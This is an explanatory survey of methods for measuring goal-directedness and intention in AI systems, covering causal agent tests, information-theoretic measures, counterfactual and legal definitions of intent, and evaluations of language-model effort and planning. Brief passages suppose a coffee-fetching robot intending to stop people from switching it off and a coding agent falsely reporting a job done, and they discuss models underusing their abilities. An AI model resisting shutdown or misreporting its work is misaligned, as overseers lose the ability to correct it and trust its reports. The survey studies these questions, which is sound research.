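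They illustrate the test with another mouse between two squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese in 70% of trials. An experimenter then makes several changes, each for long enough that the mouse can learn about it:

1. She usually puts the cheese on the left. If the mouse starts going left, its choice depends on where the cheese tends to be.
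2. She makes the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side 75% of the time. A mouse that wants the cheese on the right should now set off to the left.
3. She hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, and changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.
4. She stops the mouse's choice from having any effect, and moves the cheese again. If the mouse still changes its choice, it isn't doing so for the sake of the result.

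Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into a procedure that identifies which parts of a system are decisions and which are goals. They prove that it gives the right answer, but only under strong assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy.

A thermostat on its own fails the test because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. A designer who had known about the cooler would have wired the thermostat the other way round, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to a change in what actions do but the finished policy usually doesn't.

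A coding agent is a harder case because its model doesn't change while it works, although the text the model reads does. Suppose a project's "test" command now deletes files, and a note in the project documents this. An agent that reads the note and runs the tests another way has adapted without retraining. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases what it calls functional agency on this kind of adaptation, and doesn't require conscious experience.

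MacDermott and Everitt worked on both *Discovering Agents* and MEG, and the later paper criticises the earlier one. The causal test gives only a yes or no, and nobody has turned it into a practical tool. The analyst must also label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms". Without these labels, the test does not identify the same mouse as an agent. However, changing the world can show that a system has been assigned the wrong goal when MEG would miss the error. If a vacuum cleaner's charger always stands in the same corner, "reach the charger" and "reach the corner" predict its behaviour equally well until someone moves the charger.

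### Comparing a policy with random ones

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted something easier to compute. They imagine two ways of generating policies. One picks a policy at random, and the other picks a random reward function and then finds a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio

*G* = *P*(policy | random reward) / *P*(policy | random policy).

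In practice, a trained classifier estimates which method produced a policy. If both methods are equally common and the classifier gives a 90% chance that the policy came from the random-reward method, *G* is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A variant uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, because earning them should require planning further ahead.

In tests on 10,000 small artificial environments, the most useful clue to whether a policy was goal-directed was whether it stayed where it was. Policies that moved on and could reach more places looked more goal-directed. This makes sense when rewards are chosen at random, but the same test would make a security robot whose job is to stay by a door look less goal-directed.

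They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on maths problems, using feedback on one randomly chosen fragment of each text, on ten fragments, or on all of them. A classifier trained to distinguish the one-fragment and all-fragment models by their internal activity also ranked all three models correctly on a different set of problems. The kind of feedback therefore leaves a recognisable trace, but connecting that trace with having goals requires a further argument.

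Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals leave such traces. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier given the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. They argue that this is because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. This result is compatible with Xu and Rivera's, since their classifier used the networks' activity rather than their weights.

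### Reading beliefs and goals into a machine

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that we know exactly how a machine works inside. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which the decision-maker can't see the full state of the world.) They ask whether we can consistently read the machine's internal states as beliefs and its outputs as the best actions for some goal. There are two conditions:

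- Each internal state stands for a set of probabilities about the hidden part of the world, and when an input arrives, the next internal state must stand for the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives.
- The machine's output must be the best action for its goal, given those probabilities.

Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which we read as its probability that the world is in condition 1 rather than condition 2. It takes action 1 if the number is below 0.1188, and action 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0.5 and the sensor then reads "2" twice. The number falls to 0.12 and then to about 0.105, exactly as Bayes' rule requires for this problem, so the machine switches from action 2 to action 1.

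A machine that only approximates Bayes' rule fails this test. The machine's beliefs must be consistent with each other but need not match the real world, so a machine with no outputs could pass the belief condition while "believing" that it was influencing its surroundings. Kenton and colleagues' test, by contrast, depends on how the system responds to changes in what its actions really do.

McGregor, Virgo and colleagues drop the requirement to know the machine's internal workings and consider only its behaviour. They count any combination of goal and imagined world as an interpretation of the machine if its behaviour would be optimal for that goal in that world. Every system then has at least one interpretation, though it may be trivial. They describe this as a kind of "no-go theorem" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour. They acknowledge that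 they can't yet determine which interpretations are better within their framework, and suspect that this will depend on limits on memory and other resources.

Their work also shows how hard it is to separate beliefs from goals. Suppose a robot must get a message through at least once. It sends the message by a radio that has a 90% chance of working, and gets no reply either way. If the radio worked, the robot has already succeeded. Its next action matters only if the radio is broken, so it should sound its horn. To an observer, the robot seems to believe that the radio is broken, although the radio probably works. We can explain the robot's behaviour either by a false belief about the radio or by a goal that it needs to achieve only once.

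### Does the answer depend on the observer?

These methods give different answers even for a simple thermostat. The table lists each paper's own conclusion where there is one, and otherwise the result of applying the paper's definition.

| Method | Verdict on the thermostat | What the observer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Borderline | The goals and rules to consider, and how to weigh them |
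| MEG | Up to 1 bit per decision for keeping the room near its setting | The results that could be goals |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent alone, but an agent together with its design process | The boundary of the system, and which variables are mechanisms |
| Xu and Rivera | Depends on the possible states and rewards | How to generate the random policies |
| Biehl and Virgo | Passes, if we read its state as a belief that the room is cold | The hidden world and the goal |
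| McGregor and colleagues | Passes, as everything does | The imagined world and the goal |

David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference, because someone must first decide, for instance, where the system ends and what would count as a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard likewise conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They argue, among other reasons, that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just food, and it may want it now or for later. They also object that the models assume a single agent in a world that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and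 the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable.

They also describe cases in which the results seem odd. If there is no cheese, or if every move leads to the same place, MEG is 0 because random behaviour is as good as any other. They worry that we then can't tell whether the mouse is pursuing a goal. But 0 is the right answer for a measure of evidence, because a mouse in an empty box may well want cheese, but its movements can't show it.

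Whether the measures are still useful despite being relative depends on which choices affect the answer. In Orseau and colleagues' method, the initial odds often matter little. Suppose a sceptic gives the agent explanation an initial chance of 1% instead of 50%. She should raise it to about 90% after the straight path to the magenta balloon, and to about 99.9% after the longer path to the blue balloon.

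The choice of explanations to compare matters much more. In another of Orseau and colleagues' tests, the triangle heads for one balloon and then changes course for the green one. The device explanation scores 64.5, where lower is better. If the agent explanation assumes that goals can't change, it scores 92.1, and the odds are about a trillion to one in favour of a device. If it allows goals to change, it scores 30.3, and the odds are about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. Someone who saw only one of these results would be almost certain of the conclusion, and seeing a longer path of the same kind wouldn't necessarily correct her.

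We can still test one description of a goal against another by using each to predict behaviour in new situations. For example, we can move the vacuum cleaner's charger out of its corner, or offer the mouse a different piece of cheese to help show whether it wanted the original one. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the possible distinctions are endless, but most of them make no difference in the situations a given machine will meet. If two descriptions of its goal never lead to different predictions, a user doesn't need to choose between them.

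The measures are relative to the observer's choices but still useful. Like the scores for self-determination, a MEG score is definite once the observer has chosen the target, the available actions and the situations. A claim that a system has no goals is much harder to justify, because a score of 0 for one target gives no information about targets that nobody measured. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a missing target can make a highly goal-directed system look aimless.

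## What separates an intended result from a side effect?

A driverless taxi brakes hard for a pedestrian who steps into the road. The pedestrian is unhurt, but the van behind runs into the taxi. Braking caused both results, and the taxi's computer may have predicted both, yet most people would say the taxi braked to protect the pedestrian rather than to cause the collision. Measures of goal-directedness show how well a goal predicts an action, but here we have to sort the results of a single action into intended results and side effects.

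The distinction often matters for blame. Under the doctrine of double effect, for instance, an action with a bad effect may be permissible if the agent intends only the good effects, doesn't use the bad one as a means, and does more good than harm.

### Intention as commitment

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that an intention is a commitment, not just a very strong desire. A woman may strongly want to spend Saturday in Paris and just as strongly want to stay at home. Once she intends to go, she stops weighing the two and starts working out how to get there. In Bratman's planning theory, intentions are parts of unfinished plans. They give the agent problems to solve, such as which train to take, and rule out conflicting options, such as inviting friends round on Saturday.

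An expected side effect doesn't guide planning the way an intended result does. A patient who goes to the dentist expects pain, but she doesn't look for ways to cause it, and she will happily accept an injection that prevents it.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque expressed this view in formal logic in their 1990 paper *Intention is choice with commitment*. Roughly, an agent intends a result if it has chosen that result as a goal, has at least the start of a plan for reaching it, and won't drop the goal until it believes it has succeeded or cannot succeed. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) describes a further clause that excludes results the agent wanted but reached only by accident.

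Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned the same idea into a software design, the belief-desire-intention architecture. Such a program stores its beliefs about the world, its desired states, and the plans it has adopted. On each cycle it updates its beliefs from its sensors, considers its options, commits to one and carries out the next step. An early example, the Procedural Reasoning System, controlled a mobile robot called Flakey at the research institute SRI International.

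Rao and Georgeff also distinguished degrees of commitment. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner intends to clean the kitchen but finds the door shut. A blindly committed robot keeps trying until it believes the kitchen is clean. A single-minded one gives up once it believes it can't get in. An open-minded one also gives up if cleaning the kitchen stops being one of its goals, perhaps because the owner cancels the job.

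A tester can read the intentions of such a program from its list. The taxi's list might include "stop before the pedestrian" and nothing about the van. She should still check that the listed items actually guide the planning, since a programmer can label any piece of data an "intention". A larger difficulty is that a trained neural network usually has no such list.

### Would the taxi have braked anyway?

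Other definitions need no labelled component. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) models an agent as having probabilistic beliefs about what causes what and a utility for each possible outcome. Roughly, the agent intends to affect a result if it would have had no reason to act had that result been guaranteed without the action.

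To apply this to the taxi, suppose that hitting the pedestrian has a utility of −1,000, the rear collision −10, and the delay from braking −1. The taxi assigns a probability of 1 to being hit by the van if it brakes. The table gives the utility of each choice when different results are guaranteed.

| Guaranteed whatever the taxi does | Braking | Driving on | Does the taxi still brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
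| Nothing | −11 | −1,000 | Yes |
| The pedestrian is safe | −11 | 0 | No |
| The van hits the taxi | −11 | −1,010 | Yes |
| Both | −11 | −10 | No |

Suppose a taxi brakes to protect a pedestrian and a van hits the taxi. The pedestrian's safety is an intended result, because the taxi would have no reason to brake if the pedestrian were guaranteed to be safe anyway. The collision is a side effect, because the taxi would still brake even if the van were going to hit it either way.

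Formally, let *a* be the action taken, *a*′ an alternative, and *u* the utility. The agent intends to affect a set of results *O* if some set *O*′ that includes *O* satisfies

E[*u*(*a*)] ≤ max<sub>*a*′</sub> E[*u*(*a*′, with *O*′ fixed as *a* would have left it)],

and no smaller set does. The last row of the table shows why the set must be as small as possible. Guaranteeing both results also stops the taxi from braking, but the collision adds nothing, since the pedestrian's safety is enough by itself.

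Sometimes the set of guaranteed outcomes has to include more than one. If two pedestrians are in the road and only one is guaranteed to be safe, the taxi still has reason to brake for the other. Braking becomes pointless only when the safety of both is guaranteed, so the taxi intends to protect both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make this point with a bomber who wants two people dead and would act to kill either one alone.

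Under a further condition, the outcome an agent intends is the one with the highest expected utility among those it considers possible. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "hopes" is often a more natural word than "intends" when success is unlikely.

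The answer can depend on the analyst's choices, such as which alternatives to consider. Suppose a philanthropist funds five schools and four clinics when he could have funded two schools and five clinics. If we compare his choice with both the other programme and doing nothing, the definition implies that he intended to help only the schools. If we compare it only with doing nothing, the definition implies that he intended to help the clinics too.

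What counts as intended also depends on how finely the results are divided. In a well-known puzzle, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man stops it before it reaches five others. If "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables, she intended only the first. If one variable covers both, she intended his death. Similarly, if the taxi's model doesn't separate stopping suddenly from getting hit, the collision counts as an intended means of saving the pedestrian.

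### Intentions in particular circumstances

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the main idea of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition but criticise its rule about the best outcome. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos to keep a user watching. The algorithm's best outcome is for the user to fall asleep with the app running, which it can't influence. The definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when he is asleep.

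The revised definition therefore assigns intentions to particular settings, meaning ways the circumstances could be. Let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative. The agent intentionally causes a result in a setting if the result belongs to a set *Y*, and the setting to a set *W*, for which

E[*u* under π] ≤ E[*u* under π̂, with *Y* fixed in *W* to the values that π would give].

Both sets must again be as small as possible. The algorithm then intends the user to watch if its choice of video determines whether he watches, but not if he is asleep.

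The definition also counts necessary means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and operate the machine, because it would skip either step if someone else had already done it. It may also intend to stop people from switching it off before it finishes.

### Testing a game player and a language model

These definitions depend on the agent's beliefs and utilities, which are hard to inspect in a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, which tests whether the system changes what it does when a result is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always chooses the best policy, however its environment changes, and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better.

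They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin at the end. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so it didn't intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it, which suggests that it did intend to get the coin.

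Ward and colleagues tested only one language model, GPT-4. They gave it a prompt, then added a sentence that guaranteed some result and checked whether the meaning of its answer changed.

| Task | Added fact | Change | Naive conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a user who may be having a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is coming | Stops urging a call for help and discusses aspirin | It intended the user to get medical help |
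| Make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | Stops hinting | It intended the user to say it |
| The same | The user says "apple" | Keeps hinting at a banana | It didn't intend "apple" |
| Translate instructions for making an explosive | The user already knows how to make it | Refuses | It intended the user to learn how |

In another version of the banana game, the prompt included a rule that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey", then changed its hints once the user had said it, as the definition requires for an intended means.

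The last row of the table shows how the test can mislead. Ward and colleagues consider two explanations for the result. GPT-4 may not have connected the foreign text with an explosive until the added sentence named it, in which case it didn't intend to teach the user about explosives. Or it may have recognised the instructions from the start, and the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, it may have intended to teach the user.

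Each demonstration is a single exchange, so the results do not show how often GPT-4 behaves this way. A fairer test would repeat each exchange many times and add irrelevant sentences of similar length, because a model's answer can change with the wording alone. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the results describe a model several generations older than those in use in 2026.

The test also depends on what counts as a change. If sunshine keeps a room warm, a thermostat leaves the heating off, but its rule, "heat if it's cold", hasn't changed. If a change in behaviour is enough, the test implies that the thermostat intended the room to be warm. Formally, the test requires a change of policy, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how far that term fits a language model. They add that the test is more appropriate the better we can describe a system as a rational agent, which is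 a reason to take the result less seriously for a thermostat.

### Purpose and foresight in law

Criminal law often holds people responsible for foreseen side effects as well as for their aims. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template, someone acts purposely if a result is her "conscious object", and knowingly if she is aware that it is "practically certain". English law has a similar category, oblique intent, which can be enough for murder. It requires that the result was virtually certain and that the defendant knew this.

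The standard example is a plane owner who puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will die. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, works through this case with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and finds that the owner intended the payment but not the deaths. He therefore adds a separate rule for side effects. An agent that intends some result also obliquely intends a side effect if either of these probabilities, as the agent estimates them, is above a threshold *C*:

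- *P*(side effect | action)
- *P*(side effect | action and intended result)

The second probability deals with unreliable plans. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the deaths are unlikely overall but certain if the plan succeeds, so the bomb's unreliability doesn't spare the owner a finding of intent.

If the threshold *C* is 95%, the taxi obliquely intends the rear collision when it estimates the chance of one at 98%, but not when it estimates the chance at 30%, whether or not the pedestrian survives. Ashton added the numerical threshold; the legal tests give no percentage. Even if the taxi obliquely intended the collision, it wouldn't be a criminal, because algorithms aren't legal persons and can't at present commit crimes. A court would also presumably accept saving a life as a justification.

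Ashton's definition of direct intent has four conditions. The agent must have had another option, been able to observe or infer the result, and foreseen that its action could cause it. It must also have aimed at the result, either explicitly or implicitly. An implicit aim requires only that some other action was less likely to cause the result.

The clause seems too broad. Braking was more likely than driving on to cause a rear collision, so the taxi would have directly intended the collision. By the same reasoning, the plane owner directly intended the deaths, although Ashton treats them as the standard case of oblique intent. He defends the clause as a description of how courts infer aims from actions. It may work as a rule of evidence, but as a definition it fails to distinguish an aim from a foreseen side effect.

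A court can't read a defendant's thoughts, but it may be able to inspect an algorithm's predictions. This won't always help, because some reinforcement-learning methods choose actions without explicitly predicting their results. Ashton also considers intentions for the future. Releasing an algorithm with a fixed policy can commit it to a particular act if a certain situation arises. If that act would be a crime, he notes, English law on criminal attempts might imply that the offence has begun on the day of release.

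### Intention as a matter of degree

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, a paper hosted by Utrecht University, propose a graded measure that uses no goals, beliefs or utilities. It needs only a record of an agent's actions and the events around it. Like the measures of self-determination, it is based on information theory, and it has five parts:

| Feature | What it measures | Expected in intentional action |
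|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Uncertainty about the next action, given the surroundings | Fairly high |
| Control | How far events counted against the action the agent took | High |
| Memory | Information that past actions give about the next one | High |
| Endogeny | How little any single event adds to a prediction of the next action | High |
| Complexity | Information about the next action that events give only in combination | High |

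Control is the least familiar. If an action has probability *p*(*α*) overall and *p*(*α* | *e*) after an event *e*, the measure uses

log<sub>2</sub> [*p*(*α* | *e*) / *p*(*α*)]

whenever this is negative. Suppose a coding agent runs the tests after 80% of its edits, but after only 20% when an unrelated warning appears. If it runs them despite the warning, the logarithm is −2, which adds 2 bits to its control score. The idea is that an agent with an intention carries on despite distractions.

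No single feature is enough to establish intention. An agent that picks its actions by rolling a die has plenty of conflict but no intentions. A clock would probably score high on conflict, memory and endogeny, as it does on the measures of self-determination, but it would score zero on control and complexity.

Pandžić and colleagues expect agents that plan with a model of the world to score high on memory, endogeny and complexity, and simple reflex agents to score low, but they acknowledge that the framework lacks empirical validation. Their prediction that a random agent will score low on endogeny also seems to conflict with the formula, which should give it the highest possible score because no event helps to predict random actions. They set no cut-offs and no rule for combining the five scores.

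The taxi's emergency stop would probably count as a reflex on the graded measure, since one event, a person in the road, almost completely predicts it. The counterfactual definitions nevertheless imply that the taxi intended to keep the pedestrian safe. The graded measure describes how an agent selects its actions and has no term for what those actions cause, so it can't distinguish the pedestrian's safety from the rear collision.

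### Backup brakes and mistaken beliefs

Now suppose the road behind the taxi is empty, and a separate backup brake would stop the taxi 99 times in 100 if the main program didn't. The main program brakes because of the one time in 100 the backup would fail. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition averages over all the cases the agent considers possible, so under it the taxi intends the pedestrian to be safe.

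Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent doesn't intentionally cause a result in a setting where every available policy would have led to it. So if the backup would have worked on this occasion, the taxi didn't intentionally cause the pedestrian's safety, even though it had no way of knowing when it braked that the backup would work. This is a reasonable account of what the braking achieved but a poor explanation of why the taxi braked, which shouldn't depend on a fact the taxi couldn't know.

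Mistaken beliefs raise a different problem. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. Both counterfactual definitions correctly give this result because they use the man's own beliefs, and he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle. Ashton's definitions also use the agent's beliefs, so someone who plants a fake bomb, thinking it's real, has the same intent as someone who plants a working one.

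A taxi that brakes for a reflection in a shop window can therefore intend to protect a pedestrian who isn't there. The behavioural test could miss this intention because the tester changes the real world and assumes that the taxi perceives it as she does. She can't guarantee the safety of a pedestrian who doesn't exist, so she would have to change what the taxi perceives, for example by making a solid barrier appear between the taxi and the reflected figure. If the taxi then drove on, that would be evidence that it had been braking to protect the figure.

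## How goal-directed are language-model agents when tested?

A low success rate doesn't show whether an agent lacked ability or effort. Suppose a coding agent is asked to speed up a slow program. It times the program once, changes one line and reports that the job is done, although the program is no faster. Perhaps the agent couldn't find the cause of the delay, or perhaps it could have by timing each part of the program separately, but didn't. A time horizon doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it depends only on which tasks a model completes. Maximum entropy goal-directedness also mixes ability with effort, because an incompetent agent's choices are hard to predict from its goal even when it uses all its ability.

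Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities to reach the goal it has been set. "Effort" here means only this, and not any feeling of trying. Their formula is

GD = (*R*<sub>actual</sub> − *R*<sub>random</sub>) / (*R*<sub>full</sub> − *R*<sub>random</sub>),

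where *R*<sub>actual</sub> is the model's average result, *R*<sub>random</sub> is the average result of choosing actions at random, and *R*<sub>full</sub> is the best average result possible with the model's abilities.

Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Random choices would produce a tower 15 centimetres high on average, the model could reach 19 centimetres if it used its full ability, and it actually reaches 17. Its score is (17 − 15) / (19 − 15) = 0.5. A weaker model that could build no higher than 17 centimetres would score 1 for the same tower. A negative score means the model did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the tester underestimated its ability.

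### Stacking blocks

Nobody can observe *R*<sub>full</sub> directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing each ability separately. The models work through text with three, four or five imaginary blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. A model can ask for a block's height, but the answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. The researchers tell the models in the instructions that repeated measurements help. If two blocks are 8 and 9 centimetres tall, one measurement of each puts them in the wrong order about one time in five, while averaging four measurements of each cuts this to about one in 20.

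There are four main tasks:

| Task | What the model must do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers | Those three, plus building a stated arrangement |
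| Combined | Do the same, starting without the heights | All five |

For the first task, the researchers measure the model's errors when it estimates the height of a single block. A simulation then adds errors like these to the true heights in the main task and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of these simulated towers is *R*<sub>full</sub>. In the plan-and-execute task, the environment replaces one action in five with a random one and adds an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to one update in five.

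The researchers queried eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most then failed to arrange the blocks as well as possible. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but continued without doing so.

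Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. They did not do the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but they scored very high on it because they built towers about as well as they did in the separate test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a stated arrangement almost perfectly, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the arrangement, so they scored lower.

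The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. With some exceptions among the Gemini models, the order was also similar on two other tests, one of whether a model rebuilt a fallen tower and one of how many measurements it took when asked for a single height. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But all these tests involve the same blocks, and the researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields before treating the property as established.

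Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

A low score might still reflect a lack of ability. Remembering to measure carefully while planning a tower could be a separate skill, which separate tests of measuring and planning would miss. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The longer text in the larger tasks didn't explain the drop either. The scores could also be too high, since a model that makes little effort on the separate tests will seem less able than it is.

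The model may instead be pursuing a different goal. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues accept this possibility and compare it to an animal saving energy. Their score covers only the goal in the instructions, so a low score doesn't mean a model lacks goals in general.

### Newer models

All eight models have since been superseded. The tests also left out the reasoning models of the time, which kept making up the environment's replies. The method may still be useful, but the scores are a poor guide to agents in late 2026.

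In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) studied effort in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and ended some prompts with an appeal to perform well. AI judges that couldn't see the prompts preferred the text written after the appeal in about 77% of the comparisons that had a winner. The improvement was statistically reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

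By default, these models evidently write less well than they can, at least by the judges' standards. But the appeal also made the essays, abstracts and incident reports longer, and the judges tended to favour longer ones, so length may explain some of the gain. Zhou and Ackerman didn't estimate what each model could do at its best, so their results can't be converted into scores on Everitt and colleagues' scale.

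### Crossing a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it a text map showing walls, a goal and its own position, and asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model chose one step at a time, and a step counted as correct if it lay on a shortest route.

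| Grid size | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 97.3% | 95.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

| Wall density | 0 (open) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 (maze without loops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 94.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 66.6% |

In a maze without loops, only one of the four possible moves is correct at any point, so random moves would score 25%. The model did far better than that even in the hardest mazes. Accuracy alone can't show whether its errors there came from lack of ability or lack of effort. Some of the errors may be due to the "low" reasoning setting, which the researchers used because the model otherwise didn't finish reasoning on large, dense grids.

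They also rotated the grids by a quarter turn, reflected them, transposed them, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference across 300 pairs of grids. This is good evidence against a simple habit, such as a preference for moving right, which would look like goal-directedness whenever the goal was on the right.

In another test, the model had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its incorrect steps were towards the key. When a grid had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in about 67% of runs.

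Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. They also explained at length in the instructions how keys and doors work, including that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door, and this may have acted as a hint. A test with an equally conspicuous object that the instructions don't mention would help to separate these explanations.

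### What probes add

An agent can pursue its goal consistently and still take wrong turns if it has a mistaken picture of its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained probes to read the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity, predicting whether each position held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

A small neural-network probe classified about 70% of positions correctly, and up to 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, where a simpler linear probe reached only 39.1%. The neural-network probe recovered a blurred map and could label several neighbouring squares as the goal. Its top prediction for the agent's or goal's position was, on average, less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. It recovered walls less reliably. After the model reasoned about its next step, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% to 60%.

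The researchers then compared the model's steps with the best steps on its decoded map. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the errors come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The evidence that the decoded map shows what the model believed is mixed. If it did, the model's steps should fit that map better than the real grid, but about 83% of steps were right on the decoded map and about 87% on the real one. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the steps fitted the decoded maps better than the real grid. But allowing more positions also makes it easier for any step to count as right.

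Another probe predicted the model's next ten steps all at once. It got the next step right 41.5% of the time using activity from before the model reasoned and 66.5% using activity from afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted five-step sequences better using activity from before the reasoning, getting all five steps right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. This suggests that the model represents a rough plan, but a probe that recovered only the general direction of the goal would also beat random guessing, because routes often continue in the same direction.

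As with probes for beliefs, the model may not use the information that a probe finds. To test this, the researchers took internal activity from a run in which the agent or the goal stood elsewhere and copied it into the current run. Copying it into one layer at a time never changed the model's step in 456 attempts. Copying it into all layers at once could change the step, but this is less informative because replacing all the activity for the grid is close to showing the model a different grid. Nobody has yet shown that the model relies on the particular states that the probes read, although it may still use what the probes found, since the information that guides its steps may be spread over many layers.

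Finding that a model's internal states represent the goal's position also does not show that the model is trying to reach it. The prompt marks that position with a "G", and a model asked to count the walls might represent it just as well. A useful control would be to give the model the same grids with different instructions and check whether its internal states change in a way that predicts its steps.

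### What behaviour can't settle

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove that behaviour leaves important questions about an agent open, which makes evidence from inside a model matter more. This holds even when the observer's job is made easier by assuming that the agent has a model of what causes what, correctly predicts the effects of its actions in familiar surroundings, and chooses whatever it expects to work best. They also assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise.

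Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the training data, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. The AI must now treat people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the training patients had naturally. The training data show how the treatments work for those patients, but not for the other 60% if a drug changed their blood pressure. At least two causal models fit the data perfectly:

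| Causal model | A works for | B works for | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second | 80% | 40% | A |

An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so she can't predict its choice. Given the data, the AI could expect B's success rate to be anywhere from 40 percentage points below A's to 80 above, a narrower range than the 100 below to 100 above that is possible without the data. However, if the AI learns that something has changed but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out either choice.

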